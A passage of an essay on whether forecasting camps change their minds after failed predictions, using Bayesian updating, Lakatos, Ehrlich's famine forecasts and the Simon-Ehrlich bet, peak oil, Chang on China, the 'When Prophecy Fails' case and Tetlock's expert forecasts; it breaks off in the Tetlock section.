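# Do optimist and pessimist camps change their minds? The record on population, oil, China and AI risk

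## What would count as a camp changing its mind

Disputes about the future can last for decades between the same two camps, one optimistic and one pessimistic. A camp is a group of people who hold the same general view of one question for years and are known for it. In 1968 the American biologist Paul Ehrlich warned in *The Population Bomb* that population growth would bring mass famine. Through the 2000s some geologists, bankers and environmentalists warned that world oil output would soon start falling. In 2001 the American lawyer Gordon Chang predicted in *The Coming Collapse of China* that Communist Party rule would last ten years at most.

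None of this happened on schedule, and all three camps still had members afterwards. A similar dispute concerns whether advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. A small group of writers was already arguing about it in the 2000s, and it has drawn far more public attention since 2022. To judge whether such camps learn from events, people first need to agree on what learning would look like to an outsider.

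### The thesis and the date

Chang's book contains both a core thesis, which is a general claim that a camp defends, and a dated forecast, which names an outcome and a time and can therefore turn out false. He stated the thesis in a foreword of June 2002, writing of China's opening to the world that "at some point in this process the centrally directed system has to fail." This sets no deadline. He made the forecast in the original foreword, where he conceded that no one knew for sure how long China had, and then wrote that Beijing had "about five years to put things right".

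The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos found the same split inside scientific theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he thought that scientists work in research programmes, each with a hard core of claims that its members protect and a surrounding belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they are willing to change. To predict tonight's sky from Newton's laws, for example, an astronomer also needs the positions and masses of the planets. If the prediction fails, something in the combination must be false, but logic alone doesn't show which part.

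Forecasters also rely on assumptions that may be wrong. To get from "the system has to fail" to a year, Chang had to assume how long insolvent banks could keep going and how much unrest the police could contain. Either assumption may have been the mistake.

Keeping the core is sometimes the right choice. If the earth goes round the sun, the nearer stars should shift slightly against the farther ones over a year. Copernicus published in 1543, but no astronomer detected the shift until 1838 because it was too small for earlier instruments. Astronomers who rejected his theory because they couldn't detect the shift would have been wrong to do so, since the earth does move.

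People with a hopeless theory can use the same defence, so Lakatos distinguished the cases by what a programme's members do after the failure. He called a programme progressive if its revised theories predict surprising new facts and some of those predictions come true. He called it degenerating if its new predictions keep failing, or if its members only explain each failure after the event. His standard example of degeneration was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that the working class would grow poorer and that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialised society, and they explained each failure after it happened.

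Lakatos set no deadline for giving up on a degenerating programme, however, and he allowed that one could recover. His test gives a sense of which way a camp is heading, but we need probabilities to work out how much a particular failure should have reduced a particular person's confidence.

### How far belief should fall

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Write H for a hypothesis and E for a piece of evidence:

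P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability someone gives the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the probability the person gave the evidence overall. The result, P(H | E), is the probability the person should give the hypothesis after seeing the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) describes it as "unconditional probability × predictive power".

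Suppose someone gives a 50% probability to a country collapsing within ten years, 20% to it collapsing later, and 30% to it never collapsing. Her core thesis, that the country will eventually collapse, has a probability of 70%. If the country survives the ten years, the other two probabilities double, because she had given that outcome a probability of 50%. Later collapse rises from 20% to 40% and no collapse from 30% to 60%, so her belief in an eventual collapse should fall from 70% to 40%.

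She began by thinking the state's collapse more likely than not, and the evidence should have lowered her estimate to 40 per cent. That is still a serious probability for such an event, and she may yet turn out to be right. But if she goes on writing as she did before, she has not taken in the evidence.

The reason is easier to see in odds. She started with odds of 7 to 3 on the thesis. Ten quiet years had a probability of only 2/7 if the thesis is true, because she had put 50 of her 70 percentage points on an early collapse, and were certain if it is false. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the thesis is true than if it is false, is therefore 2/7. Multiplying 7/3 by 2/7 gives new odds of 2 to 3, which is 40% again.

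The rules of probability also require a prior to equal the average of the beliefs a person might end up with, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If the collapse had come in time, the pessimist's belief in the thesis would have risen to 100%. Without it, her belief fell to 40%. Each outcome had a 50% chance, so the average is 70%, which was her prior. A pessimist who would have become more confident after a collapse therefore has to become less confident when it doesn't come.

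Other people facing the same ten quiet years should move by different amounts, depending on how much they had staked on the decade.

| Forecaster | Collapse within ten years | Collapse later | No collapse | Belief in eventual collapse: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term pessimist | 50% | 20% | 30% | 70% | 40% |
| Patient pessimist | 10% | 60% | 30% | 70% | 67% |
| Certain pessimist | 70% | 30% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
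| Optimist | 10% | 10% | 80% | 20% | 11% |

The patient pessimist rightly keeps nearly the same view, though she had made few claims that could be checked within ten years. The optimist becomes somewhat more confident. He and the near-term pessimist began 50 points apart and should end 29 apart, even though neither has persuaded the other.

A pessimist who is certain can never change their mind. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) illustrates this with Sherlock Holmes, who is sure that one of six plaster busts hides a pearl and stays sure however many he smashes. The paper also considers a letter that has an 80% chance of being in one of eight desk drawers and a 20% chance of being somewhere else. After seven empty drawers, the chance that it is in the desk has dropped to one third, while the chance that it is in the next drawer has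 risen from 10% to one third.

Because of that second change, a forecaster who says after a failed date that the event is now closer than ever may be reasonable, as long as she adds that it has become less likely to happen at all. Her argument also requires something like the desk, a limited stretch of time with the event equally likely at every point in it, so someone who will wait indefinitely can't use it.

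People find this hard even when nothing is at stake for them. Falk and colleagues gave 61 students the desk problem and a matching one about a late-night bus. None produced a correct set of numbers, and only 12 got the direction of both changes right. A common error was to leave the starting figure of 80% unchanged, as if it were a fixed property of the desk. Falk and colleagues then redrew the desk with ten drawers, two of them locked to represent "somewhere else". A third of a new group of 54 solved this version, but none of the 54 could apply the method to the bus problem.

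### Five responses and the traces they leave

Few people in these disputes wrote down probabilities, but an observer can look through their articles, interviews and new editions for five responses to a failed forecast.

A stated concession is the easiest change of mind to document, since the person says publicly that the forecast was wrong. In *False Summit*, the British columnist George Monbiot (2012) wrote "We were wrong about peak oil", and went on to worry that the world had too much oil to burn safely. But a person can concede a forecast and keep the thesis behind it. Forty years after his famous book, Ehrlich told Publishers Weekly that the green revolution in farming had done better than he and his wife Anne had expected. The couple had just published another book, in which they argued that humanity was still overshooting what the planet could sustain. According to The Edgy Optimist's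 *False Prophets of Doom*, a 2026 essay, he never acknowledged his mistaken predictions at all. That is too strong, since he did concede the forecast about farming, though he kept his broader thesis.

A drop in confidence is harder to see. The best evidence would be two figures from the same person on the same question, say 70% in one year and 40% ten years later. A change from "will" to "may" is weaker evidence. Even a single figure can be useful. Kiwiblog's *Monbiot says peak oil predictions wrong* (2012) quotes Monbiot recalling that in 2003 the geophysicist Kenneth Deffeyes declared himself 99% confident of his forecast. That confidence leaves 1% for every other possibility, including a slightly later peak, a peak decades later and a mistake in the method. Once the date passes without a peak, the probabilities of those alternatives must add up to 100%, and it would be odd to give 99%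 to a slightly later peak.

To identify a date revision, an observer needs two texts by the same person that give the same thesis, with a later date in the second. As 2011 ended, Chang asked in *Foreign Policy* for one more year, as Israel National News reported. Such a request is consistent with Bayes' rule. The forecaster in the example still gives a later collapse 40%, a possibility she allowed for from the start, but she can't hold the new date with the old confidence. A missed date also doesn't always mean the thesis was bad. The Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik asked in the title of a book whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984. It did, but it collapsed less than ten years later, so an observer who dismissed his thesis in 1985 would have been badly wrong.

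In redefinition, a person changes their account of what a forecast predicted, so the evidence comes from comparing the original wording with the later claim. Looking back on *The Population Bomb*, the Ehrlichs called its scenarios "way off, especially in their timing", which is a concession with a hint of date revision. But they added that the scenarios had dealt with issues people in 1968 should have been thinking about, including famines, plagues and nuclear winter, "all events that have occurred or now still threaten". This turns a forecast of famine into a list of subjects, and the claim holds whether an event has happened or only might.

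Exit, in which someone leaves the camp or goes quiet without stating a change of view, leaves the least evidence. A list of publications that stops in a certain year is some evidence of exit, as is a new career in another field, but neither shows what the person now believes. An observer can often establish that someone left but seldom why, since people also fall silent because editors stop publishing them, or because they retire or die. Amalrik, for example, died before the Soviet Union ended.

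### Members can change while the camp does not

All five responses describe individuals, but a camp's members change over time. Imagine 100 people who each give a thesis a 70% chance of being true. Over ten years, 40 of them drop to 40% and leave the camp, 60 stay at 70%, and 40 newcomers join who also put it at 70%. Polls of the camp at the start and end would both average 70%, which would suggest that nobody had learned anything. But the average among the original 100 would have fallen to 58%.

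The numbers would tend to work out this way because people who lose confidence in the thesis have the least reason to keep attending the conferences, while those who join are already convinced by it. Newcomers also never made the failed forecast, so they have nothing to retract, although its failure bears on their views as much as on anyone's.

The older disputes show both halves of this. Three days after Monbiot's article appeared, Rob Hopkins (2012), a founder of the Transition movement of local low-energy projects, replied in *Peak Oil reviewed… Time for change!* that Monbiot had swallowed "an over-optimistic take on peak oil". Hopkins wanted to rethink how to present peak oil, not whether it was right. Monbiot had left the peak oil camp, but Hopkins remained in it. When Ehrlich died in March 2026, The Overpopulation Project's *Goodbye Paul Ehrlich* granted that some of his predictions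 had been too pessimistic but continued to support his cause.

The remedy is to follow named people over time, including those who leave the camp. Snapshots of a camp's current members will mislead. They can also mislead in the other direction, because a camp may seem to soften when its most confident members have merely retired.

### Famous failures, and the other side's record

Writers who want to calm people about a new alarm often list old ones that came to nothing. Such a list cannot show how often alarms are right, because there would be enough failures to fill an essay whether ten or fifty alarms in every hundred proved correct. Finding the rate would mean collecting alarms before knowing how they came out, so that both Amalrik's and Chang's were included. Some alarms would still be difficult to score, because people heeded them and so prevented the thing they warned of.

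Population, oil and China are famous examples largely because predictions about them did not come true on time. That makes them poor evidence of how likely the next alarm is to be false, though they are good evidence of what forecasters do after a miss.

The same tests apply to optimists, whose failed predictions tend to attract less ridicule. On China, both camps made predictions that did not come true. The Japan Times (2019) recalled that when the country joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, many expected it to liberalise as Japan, Taiwan and South Korea had done once they were fairly wealthy, and that around 2010 the conventional wisdom had turned to predicting an economic crack-up.

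On oil, Econbrowser's *The death of peak oil* (2013) revisited two assessments from 2005, one by the pessimistic oil investor T. Boone Pickens and one by the more optimistic analyst Daniel Yergin. Crude reached the $60 a barrel Pickens had forecast within two months, and by 2013 the Brent price was almost twice that. Pickens had been closer on price, at a time when commentators were declaring people like him "dead wrong". Price is only one measure, and a correct price forecast does not establish that geology limits output. But Yergin's side should have updated its view on price, by the same standard that applies to Pickens's side.

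Optimists can also avoid the test by leaving out the date. No number of years without liberalisation can disprove "China will liberalise as it grows richer". The same is true of the pessimist claim that "the system has to fail", however long the system lasts. Both camps should be asked how likely they would have thought the events of the intervening years if someone had described them in 2001.

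## The population bomb, 1968 to 2026

### Two books and their deadlines

Ehrlich began *The Population Bomb* with a testable forecast. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* quotes the 1968 edition, in which he wrote that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" whatever emergency programmes governments began, and that nothing could now prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate.

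In the prologue to the revised edition of *The Population Bomb*, copyright 1971, Ehrlich added a decade to his forecast, writing that hundreds of millions of people would starve "in the 1970s and 1980s". But in the first chapter he kept the earlier deadline. He wrote that at least ten million people, most of them children, would starve in each year of the 1970s, and that "the next nine years will probably tell the story".

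*The Population Bomb* also contained three imagined scenarios, one with a war in Thailand in 1972. Ehrlich warned that none would "come true as stated", but said that they described "the kinds of disasters that will occur". The caveat covers the war in Thailand but not the famines, which he said would happen. According to Fifth Estate's *Earth Read-Out*, the scenario he found most appealing had as many as half a billion people starving before the worst ended in about 1985.

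The brothers William and Paul Paddock put the date of their forecast in the title of *Famine 1975!*, published a year before Ehrlich's book. They proposed that the United States triage its food aid, as battlefield doctors sort the wounded by who can still benefit from treatment. Pakistan and Tunisia should receive grain, while India, Egypt and Haiti, which they considered beyond saving, should be left to starve. The American plant breeder Norman Borlaug was already developing the high-yield wheat that would defeat their forecast. According to The PorPor Books Blog, the Paddocks knew of his work but judged that it would not be enough.

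### Why the famines did not come

Several million people have died in famines since the late 1960s, far fewer than the hundreds of millions Ehrlich expected. That estimate comes from Olivia Nater of Population Connection, an American campaign group that Ehrlich co-founded. In *The response to Paul Ehrlich's death*, Nater (2026) attributes his error to his failure to foresee the success of the Green Revolution, in which farmers in poor countries took up new varieties of wheat and rice that yielded far more grain when they had enough water and fertiliser. The Breakthrough Institute's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* adds government policy and markets to the explanation for India, which Ehrlich had used as his main example.

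Reason, a libertarian magazine unsympathetic to Ehrlich, gives the long-run figures. World population rose from 3.5 billion in 1968 to 8.3 billion, yet farmers increased the daily calories available per person by more than a third. About 37% of people in developing countries were undernourished around 1970, and the latest figure for undernourishment, for 2024, is 8.2%. The death rate, which Ehrlich had said must rise, fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023, and life expectancy rose from 57 years to 73.

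Birth rates fell too, and Ehrlich had not expected that either. In the revised edition he wrote that there was "no sign" of poor countries moving to smaller families as rich ones had. He compared people who welcomed a dip in the birth rate to someone who sees spring coming on 22 December because it is two degrees warmer than the day before. He was right that one year's figures prove little, but this decline continued for half a century. He also wrote that the population was doubling about every 35 years, a pace that would have produced some 11 billion people by now. In more than half of all countries, women now have fewer than 2.1 children on average, roughly the number that keeps a population level. The United Nations expects the world population to peak at just over 10 billion around 2080.

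Smaller families made more difference in later decades than in the 1970s, because most of the people Ehrlich expected to starve in the 1970s were already alive. Food was the main reason they survived. In the Christian Science Monitor's *'Birth dearth' worries pale in comparison to overpopulation*, Ehrlich said the birth rate had fallen because governments had educated women, women had found jobs, contraception had become easier to get and large families had become more expensive.

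Ehrlich had said that the famines would come "in spite of any crash programs", which rules out the defence that people prevented them by heeding the book. There is still some truth in the idea that the book helped. *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026), by the geographer Danny Dorling in *Nature*, credits it with spreading access to contraception, although Dorling thinks that events have not justified Ehrlich's emphasis on population.

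Critics still grant parts of the wider concern. Reason's obituarist mourns the loss of species, though he thinks extinctions peaked about a century ago, and the economist Bryan Caplan, an admirer of Ehrlich's opponents, accepts that the world will deplete ocean fisheries that nobody owns. The argument has moved to whether the number of people is to blame. In 1971 Ehrlich and the environmental scientist John Holdren wrote

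I = P × A × T

where I is damage to the environment, P is population, A is consumption per person and T is the damage done per unit of consumption. Dorling points out that A is total consumption, C, divided by P. Substitute C/P for A and the population cancels, leaving I = C × T. He concludes that damage has nothing to do with population numbers.

The algebra is correct but doesn't settle the matter, because more people usually consume more in total. The two sides disagree about how much total consumption would fall if the population did. Ehrlich's core thesis, that a growing population damages the systems it lives on, could therefore be right even though his famine forecast failed.

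### A thousand dollars on five metals

Julian Simon, an economist at the University of Maryland, thought a growing population made resources more plentiful. When a material becomes scarce its price rises, and he expected people to respond by using less, finding new deposits, inventing substitutes and recycling, which would eventually leave the price lower than before the shortage.

In 1980 Simon challenged the pessimists to pick any raw materials and any period longer than a year, and bet on whether prices would rise after inflation. Ehrlich, Holdren and the physicist John Harte accepted. They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. The two sides signed a contract on 6 October 1980, according to HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight*. If the same metal cost more in September 1990 than in September 1980, after inflation, Simon would pay the difference,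 and if it cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay him. Another clause cancelled the bet if the United States was at war on the settlement date.

In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. US consumer prices had risen by about 59% in ten years, so the metals would have had to be worth about $1,587 to keep the value of the original $1,000. Subtracting the cheque from that gives their actual price, about $1,011, which is a real fall of 36%, the same figure HumanProgress gives.

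Reason and many others report a fall of more than half, but they seem to have compared the $576, in 1990 dollars, with the original $1,000, in 1980 dollars. Market prices support the smaller fall. Nickel averaged $2.96 a pound in 1980 and sold for about $5.35 at the end of August 1990, according to The Northern Miner's *PRODUCER PRICES (September 17, 1990)* (1990), so $200 worth of nickel had risen to about $360. Over the same period, $200 worth of tin had fallen to about $65 and $200 worth of tungsten to about $60. Together the three were worth about $485 in 1990 dollars. If the whole basket had lost 58% of its real value, as the mixed comparison implies, it would have been worth about $670. That would leave less than $190 for the copper and chromium, which had cost $400, but the copper alone was worth more than that.

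The Adam Smith Institute's *A little detail about the Simon Ehrlich bet* explains why three of the metals became cheaper after inflation. Copper producers learned to extract the metal from oxide ores, which they had long known about but could not use, and opened the first plant in 1982. The International Tin Council, which governments had used to keep tin prices high by buying up the metal, went bust in 1985. Chinese and Soviet tungsten flooded the market. The institute argues that Simon was betting on accidents of this kind. He thought people would keep finding new methods and cartels would keep collapsing, but he did not claim to know which metals would become cheaper as a result.

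### How much the result should have moved anyone

Simon also had good timing. Soon after the bet ended, Donella Meadows, a co-author of the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*, noted that mineral prices were at a peak in 1980 because an oil shock had made energy-intensive goods expensive. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) tested how much the starting year mattered by using US price records to simulate a bet on the same five metals for all 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the bets, with an average return of 12.8%. The decade from 1980 was among his 15 worst, and the one from 1998 was his best.

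The 99 bets are weaker evidence than they sound because they overlap. One boom year counts towards ten of them, and the whole period holds barely eleven separate decades. The count suggests that either man could have won, regardless of who was right about resources. It doesn't mean that Simon was wrong, since he had always allowed for temporary price rises and, as Econlib's *A longer term Simon Ehrlich bet* notes, admitted that he could lose.

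If the basket had a 60% chance of getting cheaper under Simon's view and a 30% chance under Ehrlich's, the fall in price was twice as likely under Simon's view, a likelihood ratio of 2. These chances are only illustrative, but they are consistent with a record in which the price fell in 38% of the decades. Someone who began undecided should move to 67% for Simon, and someone who began 80% sure of Ehrlich should still be 67% sure of him. If Ehrlich's view had left only a 5% chance of a fall, the same result would have moved the undecided person to 92% for Simon.

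Losing the bet should have changed Ehrlich's view most if he had been very confident of winning. He had picked the metals and the period, and he could have declined. In 1996 the Ehrlichs wrote that he and his colleagues had said at the time that the metals were not critical indicators, but that they thought they had a good chance of winning. That is consistent with him changing his view modestly, but hardly with him not changing it at all.

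A more basic objection is that the bet tested the wrong thing. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, argued that prices show how scarce one resource is relative to others and cannot show whether resources as a whole are running down. If he is right, the ratio was close to one and neither side had much to learn from the result. Caplan's answer, in Bet On It's *Truth Serum*, is that a bet has force because both sides agree beforehand that the measure counts, so the loser can't disown it afterwards. That is a fair rule for judging people, but it doesn't make a weak measure strong, and anyone who stayed out of the bet could still say that metal prices were the wrong measure.

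### Simon's followers and the metals boom

Metal prices rose steeply after 2000, which disappointed Simon's admirers in turn. Kiel and colleagues describe two earlier reruns of the bet, both of which left out this boom. One is from 2005. In the other, from February 2008, Mark Perry concluded that Simon would have won a second bet, but he tested only 1990 to 2000.

HumanProgress, a project that promotes Simon's ideas, did take in the later years. But it replaced inflation-adjusted prices with what it calls time prices:

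time price = price in dollars ÷ hourly pay in dollars

Suppose copper costs $4 a pound and a worker earns $20 an hour, so buying a pound takes 12 minutes of work. Ten years later copper costs $6 and the worker earns $40, so it takes 9 minutes. If other prices rose by 30% over the decade, copper has become more expensive relative to them. Ehrlich would then win under the 1980 contract, but Simon would win under the new measure, which is based on work time.

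| Rerun | Metal prices compared with | Ten-year bets | Won by Ehrlich | Won by Simon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues, 1900–2008 | Consumer prices | 99 | 61.6% | 38.4% |
| HumanProgress, 1900–2019 | Hourly pay | 110 | 45.8% | 54.2% |
| HumanProgress, war years removed | Hourly pay | 73 | 30.1% | 69.9% |

Time prices are defensible, since what matters to a worker is how long she has to work to buy something, and HumanProgress explained the change openly. But the original contract specified adjusting for inflation, and Simon's followers redefined the measure only after the old one had begun to favour Ehrlich. The new measure also gives Simon credit for anything that raises wages, even if it has nothing to do with minerals. Removing the war years follows the contract's clause, but Ehrlich would have won most of the bets it removes.

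Others on Simon's side did not revise their views. The Adam Smith Institute rejected the suggestion that Simon had been lucky. A writer for the Mises Institute, which promotes free markets, came closest to losing confidence when he wondered whether Simon had really been so "prescient" and asked what the futures markets had been predicting in 1980. That is a sensible question, because if traders already expected metals to become cheaper, Simon had no special insight. But the writer was questioning Simon's foresight, not his thesis.

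### The rematch that never happened

In May 1995 Simon offered to bet on "any trend pertaining to material human welfare", as The Scientist's *Notebook* reported. Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider replied by offering to bet $1,000 on each of 15 trends they expected to worsen by 2004. The list included global temperature, carbon dioxide, the area of virgin tropical forest, ocean fish catches per person, deaths from AIDS and the gap between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity.

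Simon refused. He said it was as if he had offered to bet that athletes would do better at the next Olympics and his opponents wanted to bet on the condition of the track. He would accept direct measures of welfare, such as life expectancy and food supply. His objection was partly fair, because carbon dioxide in the air causes harm but doesn't measure how people are living. But he too had narrowed his claim after someone took it up. He had originally said "any trend", and deaths from AIDS are surely a direct measure of welfare.

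In 2021 Pierre Desrochers, Vincent Geloso and Joanna Szurmak, economists and historians sympathetic to Simon, worked out how the 15 bets would have turned out. According to Caplan's summary, Ehrlich and Schneider would have won 11 and lost one, with three too uncertain to call. With the period extended to the latest data, Ehrlich and Schneider would still have won nine, and Simon three. AIDS deaths, for example, rose as predicted but later fell sharply. Simon did well on the measures he preferred. Life expectancy was 66.1 years at the start of the period, had risen by 2.6 years by 2004, and reached 72.6 by 2018. Only skin cancer went against him.

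Desrochers and his colleagues conceded the 15 bets on Ehrlich's terms and still concluded that events had largely validated Simon's optimism. Their conclusion makes more sense given that, as Caplan notes, each side proposed measures on which it should have expected to win even if Simon was right about the world. Simon could agree that carbon dioxide would rise without contradicting his thesis. Ehrlich could have accepted that people would live longer for another decade while they ran down soils and forests. Outcomes that both theories predict can't help anyone choose between them. The two men needed a crux, a question whose answer would change one of their minds, but neither proposed one.

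Five years after that analysis, Desrochers was still defending Simon, complaining in *A Re-Look at 'The Bet' (Simon, Ehrlich, and Paul Sabin)* (2026) that the historian Paul Sabin had cast the "morally upstanding Simon" as the main villain.

### What Ehrlich said

*The Bet* (Weeks 2014) recounts that when Ehrlich paid Simon in 1990, he enclosed a sheet of metal prices but no note. Meadows (1991) quoted him as saying, "The bet doesn't mean anything." He compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and reports, as he passes the tenth floor, that things are going well so far. Ehrlich added, "I still think the price of those metals will go up eventually." He had revised the date of his prediction without giving a new one. He also redefined the prediction, saying that metals were a minor point beside the planet's declining capacity to absorb human damage.

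Meadows also reported a bet that the optimist lost. James Hansen of NASA had wagered $100 that 1990, 1991 or 1992 would be the warmest year on record. Hugh Ellsaesser, a sceptic about global warming, took the bet, and 1990 broke the record on all three agreed measures. Ellsaesser said Hansen had "lucked out" and added, "It doesn't change my opinion of what's going on". One warm year was weak evidence too, but Ellsaesser's answer gave the lost bet even less weight than Ehrlich's did.

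Forty years after the book, in *The Population Bomb Revisited*, Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2009) made their concession about its scenarios but also claimed that its basic message was "even more important today". A view can survive a failed forecast, as the example of the patient pessimist in the previous section showed. But it is hard to see how the failure could have made the message more important, unless other evidence outweighed it. The Ehrlichs had some such evidence, including climate change, but it concerned environmental damage and did not show that the famines were any closer.

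Ehrlich's clearest change of mind came in private. After his death, a friend of thirty years wrote in Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026) that Ehrlich had admitted he "didn't know enough about economics at the time of the first bet" to see how strongly markets push commodity prices down. Ehrlich also told the friend that anyone who hadn't changed their mind in thirty years was an idiot. He had come to think that the important losses were of public goods, such as clean air and a stable climate, which nobody buys or sells, so no price rises as they decline. This explains the failure and draws a more exact thesis from it, as a change of mind should. However, the evidence is second-hand and comes from an essay that argues Ehrlich was ultimately right.

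In public he conceded less. Around the end of 2022 he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that "Humanity is not sustainable", and viewers replied with his old forecasts. According to the Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich's Population Bomb*, he answered on Twitter, "If I'm always wrong so is science". He said that his work, including *The Population Bomb*, had gone through peer review and that he had received nearly every scientific honour. None of the five responses covers this, because he defended his standing without addressing the forecast. Reviewers in 1968 could judge whether his reasoning was respectable, but they could not know how much wheat India would grow.

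### "Premature"

Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93. The New York Times described his predictions as "premature", and the Washington Examiner objected that most of them were "outright wrong". Calling a forecast premature implies that the event is still coming, so the Times was in effect revising Ehrlich's dates for him, again without giving new ones. The Examiner has the stronger case on the famines, because Ehrlich predicted them for the 1970s and food per person rose over the half-century that followed.

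Ehrlich conceded in public that the Green Revolution did better than he expected, besides what he told his friend about markets, so the Examiner went too far in calling him "utterly incapable of admitting his mistakes". He was much less willing to revisit the policies he had proposed. His 1968 book called for population control "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". By 2008 he wanted the world's population to drop voluntarily, over many decades, to between 1.5 and 2 billion, but he does not seem to have repudiated his earlier, harsher position. Dorling writes that Ehrlich expressed no regret over the book's influence on mass sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China.

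Nater's article for Population Connection concedes more than Ehrlich, the group's co-founder, did. She calls the famine predictions "unfortunate" and says that the book's openness to coercion "certainly deserves criticism". Ehrlich's mistake, she writes, was to believe that the cost of humanity's overuse of nature would be "paid in human lives within just a decade". In her view, the Green Revolution shifted the harm to the environment, because modern farming fed people by clearing forests, draining rivers and polluting the land. She also tells campaigners that "too much negativity and doom-saying are counterproductive".

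Population Connection, whose purpose is to limit population growth, states these concessions and gives reasons for them. Like The Overpopulation Project, it keeps the core thesis. Nater's explanation leaves open that the thesis could fail in future, since farmers might learn to grow as much food with less damage. But she does not say what evidence of that would change her mind. She warns, without saying when, that on its present course humanity "may well end up facing the catastrophic mass mortality" that Ehrlich predicted.

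## Studies of people whose predictions failed, 1956 to 2025

Ehrlich kept his thesis after the famines he predicted did not occur. This was consistent with a psychological theory from the 1950s that a failed prediction can make committed believers more committed. The most famous evidence for the theory came from a small group near Chicago who expected a flood.

### The flood of December 1954

Dorothy Martin, a housewife, believed that beings from other planets sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. In 1954 she announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter and several paid observers joined the group, all pretending to believe.

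No saucer came. Early on the 21st Martin produced a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had spared the world. Her followers, who had turned most reporters away until then, now contacted the press themselves. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the psychologists concluded that people who have given up a great deal for a belief, and who have fellow believers around them, will keep it after events disprove it and try harder to convert others. A year later Festinger used the case as a prominent example of his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when something they believe conflicts with something else they know.

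Festinger's private papers became available to researchers in early 2025, according to the history site Bunk. Kelly (2025) used them in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* to argue that the book's main claims are false and that its authors knew it.

For the theory to hold, the group had to have recruited little before the flood date and much more after it. Kelly found that the group had recruited hard beforehand. Charles Laughead, a physician and one of Martin's two most important followers, wrote to more than fifty editors and publishers in August 1954. The book reports that apparently none printed his letter, but the magazine *Roundhouse* ran it in September and a sequel in October. The psychologists also treated similar events differently depending on the date. In early December Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a cemetery plot salesman, and the book places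 this in the quiet period. On 18 December Martin spent an hour and a half with an air force sergeant, and the book presents this as a model of the group's missionary work.

The researchers also helped to cause what they reported. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night the prophecy failed, he pressed them to admit it, mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. When he came back and said his doubts were gone, Martin brightened, started writing and produced the message about the light. It is unclear whether she would have written it without him.

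The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a flying saucer magazine that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically", and Laughead wondered whether "it was our spirits that were lifted". Kelly calls Martin's statement a recantation, but it is closer to redefinition, since she was denying that she had ever meant the forecast literally. After that she dropped it, and none of the 24 volumes of her teachings compiled by later followers describes the flood prediction.

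However, Martin kept her broader belief that extraterrestrials were speaking to her after her dated forecast failed, and she claimed to receive messages from space for decades. Kelly thinks the fair test is the specific prophecy, because Festinger and his colleagues did not expect disappointed Christian sects to give up Christianity. That is a good answer to the book, but anyone who wants to know whether a camp will change its mind also needs to know whether the broader belief survived.

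Kelly has not convinced everyone that the older work has collapsed, according to a news report quoted in SocraticGadfly's *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (2025). But studies of other groups mostly support him on recruitment. Kelly lists a 1962 study of Pentecostals who expected the apocalypse, which found no burst of preaching afterwards. A 1983 study of a Baha'i group found that the failure left it smaller and less convinced. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses, who have named several dates, found that the failures damaged their recruiting.

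The Witnesses still exist, and groups like them have shaped what scholars believe because historians find it easier to study sects that last. An influential 1985 review held that members of religious groups usually find a way to carry on after a prophecy fails. Kelly checked the review's five examples of survival. Two of the groups had disintegrated immediately, one had lost a large share of its members, and he could not find out what had happened to another.

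All this evidence is about groups, and only a few of the individuals can be identified. It can show that a sect shrank, but not what most of those who left came to think.

*Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a forum post about Kelly's article, observes that the psychologists had themselves made a surprising prediction that failed. They published the case as a success anyway, and their account became neater over time. The 1956 book counted 33 people at the meetings in Michigan, of whom only eight were heavily committed. In 1957 Festinger wrote that Martin's group had 25 to 30 members and that they believed completely.

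### Twenty years of expert forecasts

Findings about believers in flying saucers may not apply to professors and officials, but the American psychologist Philip Tetlock studied such professionals directly in forecasting tournaments that began in 1984 and wound down by 2003. His *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported the results for 284 experts. They included government officials, professors and journalists, and their politics ranged from Marxist to libertarian, according to Tetlock's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*. A typical participant had a doctorate and twelve years' experience.

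Tetlock puts the total at 28,000 predictions. An article quoted in *the dismal performance* (ayjay, 2010) gives 82,361. The two figures probably describe the same data, because each question asked for three probabilities and a third of 82,361 is about 27,450.

*Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the book, describes the fixed form of the questions. An expert might have to say how likely it was that a country's economy would grow by less than 1.75%, by 1.75% to 3.25%, or by more. Because the three options covered every possible outcome, Tetlock could always tell afterwards which had come true.

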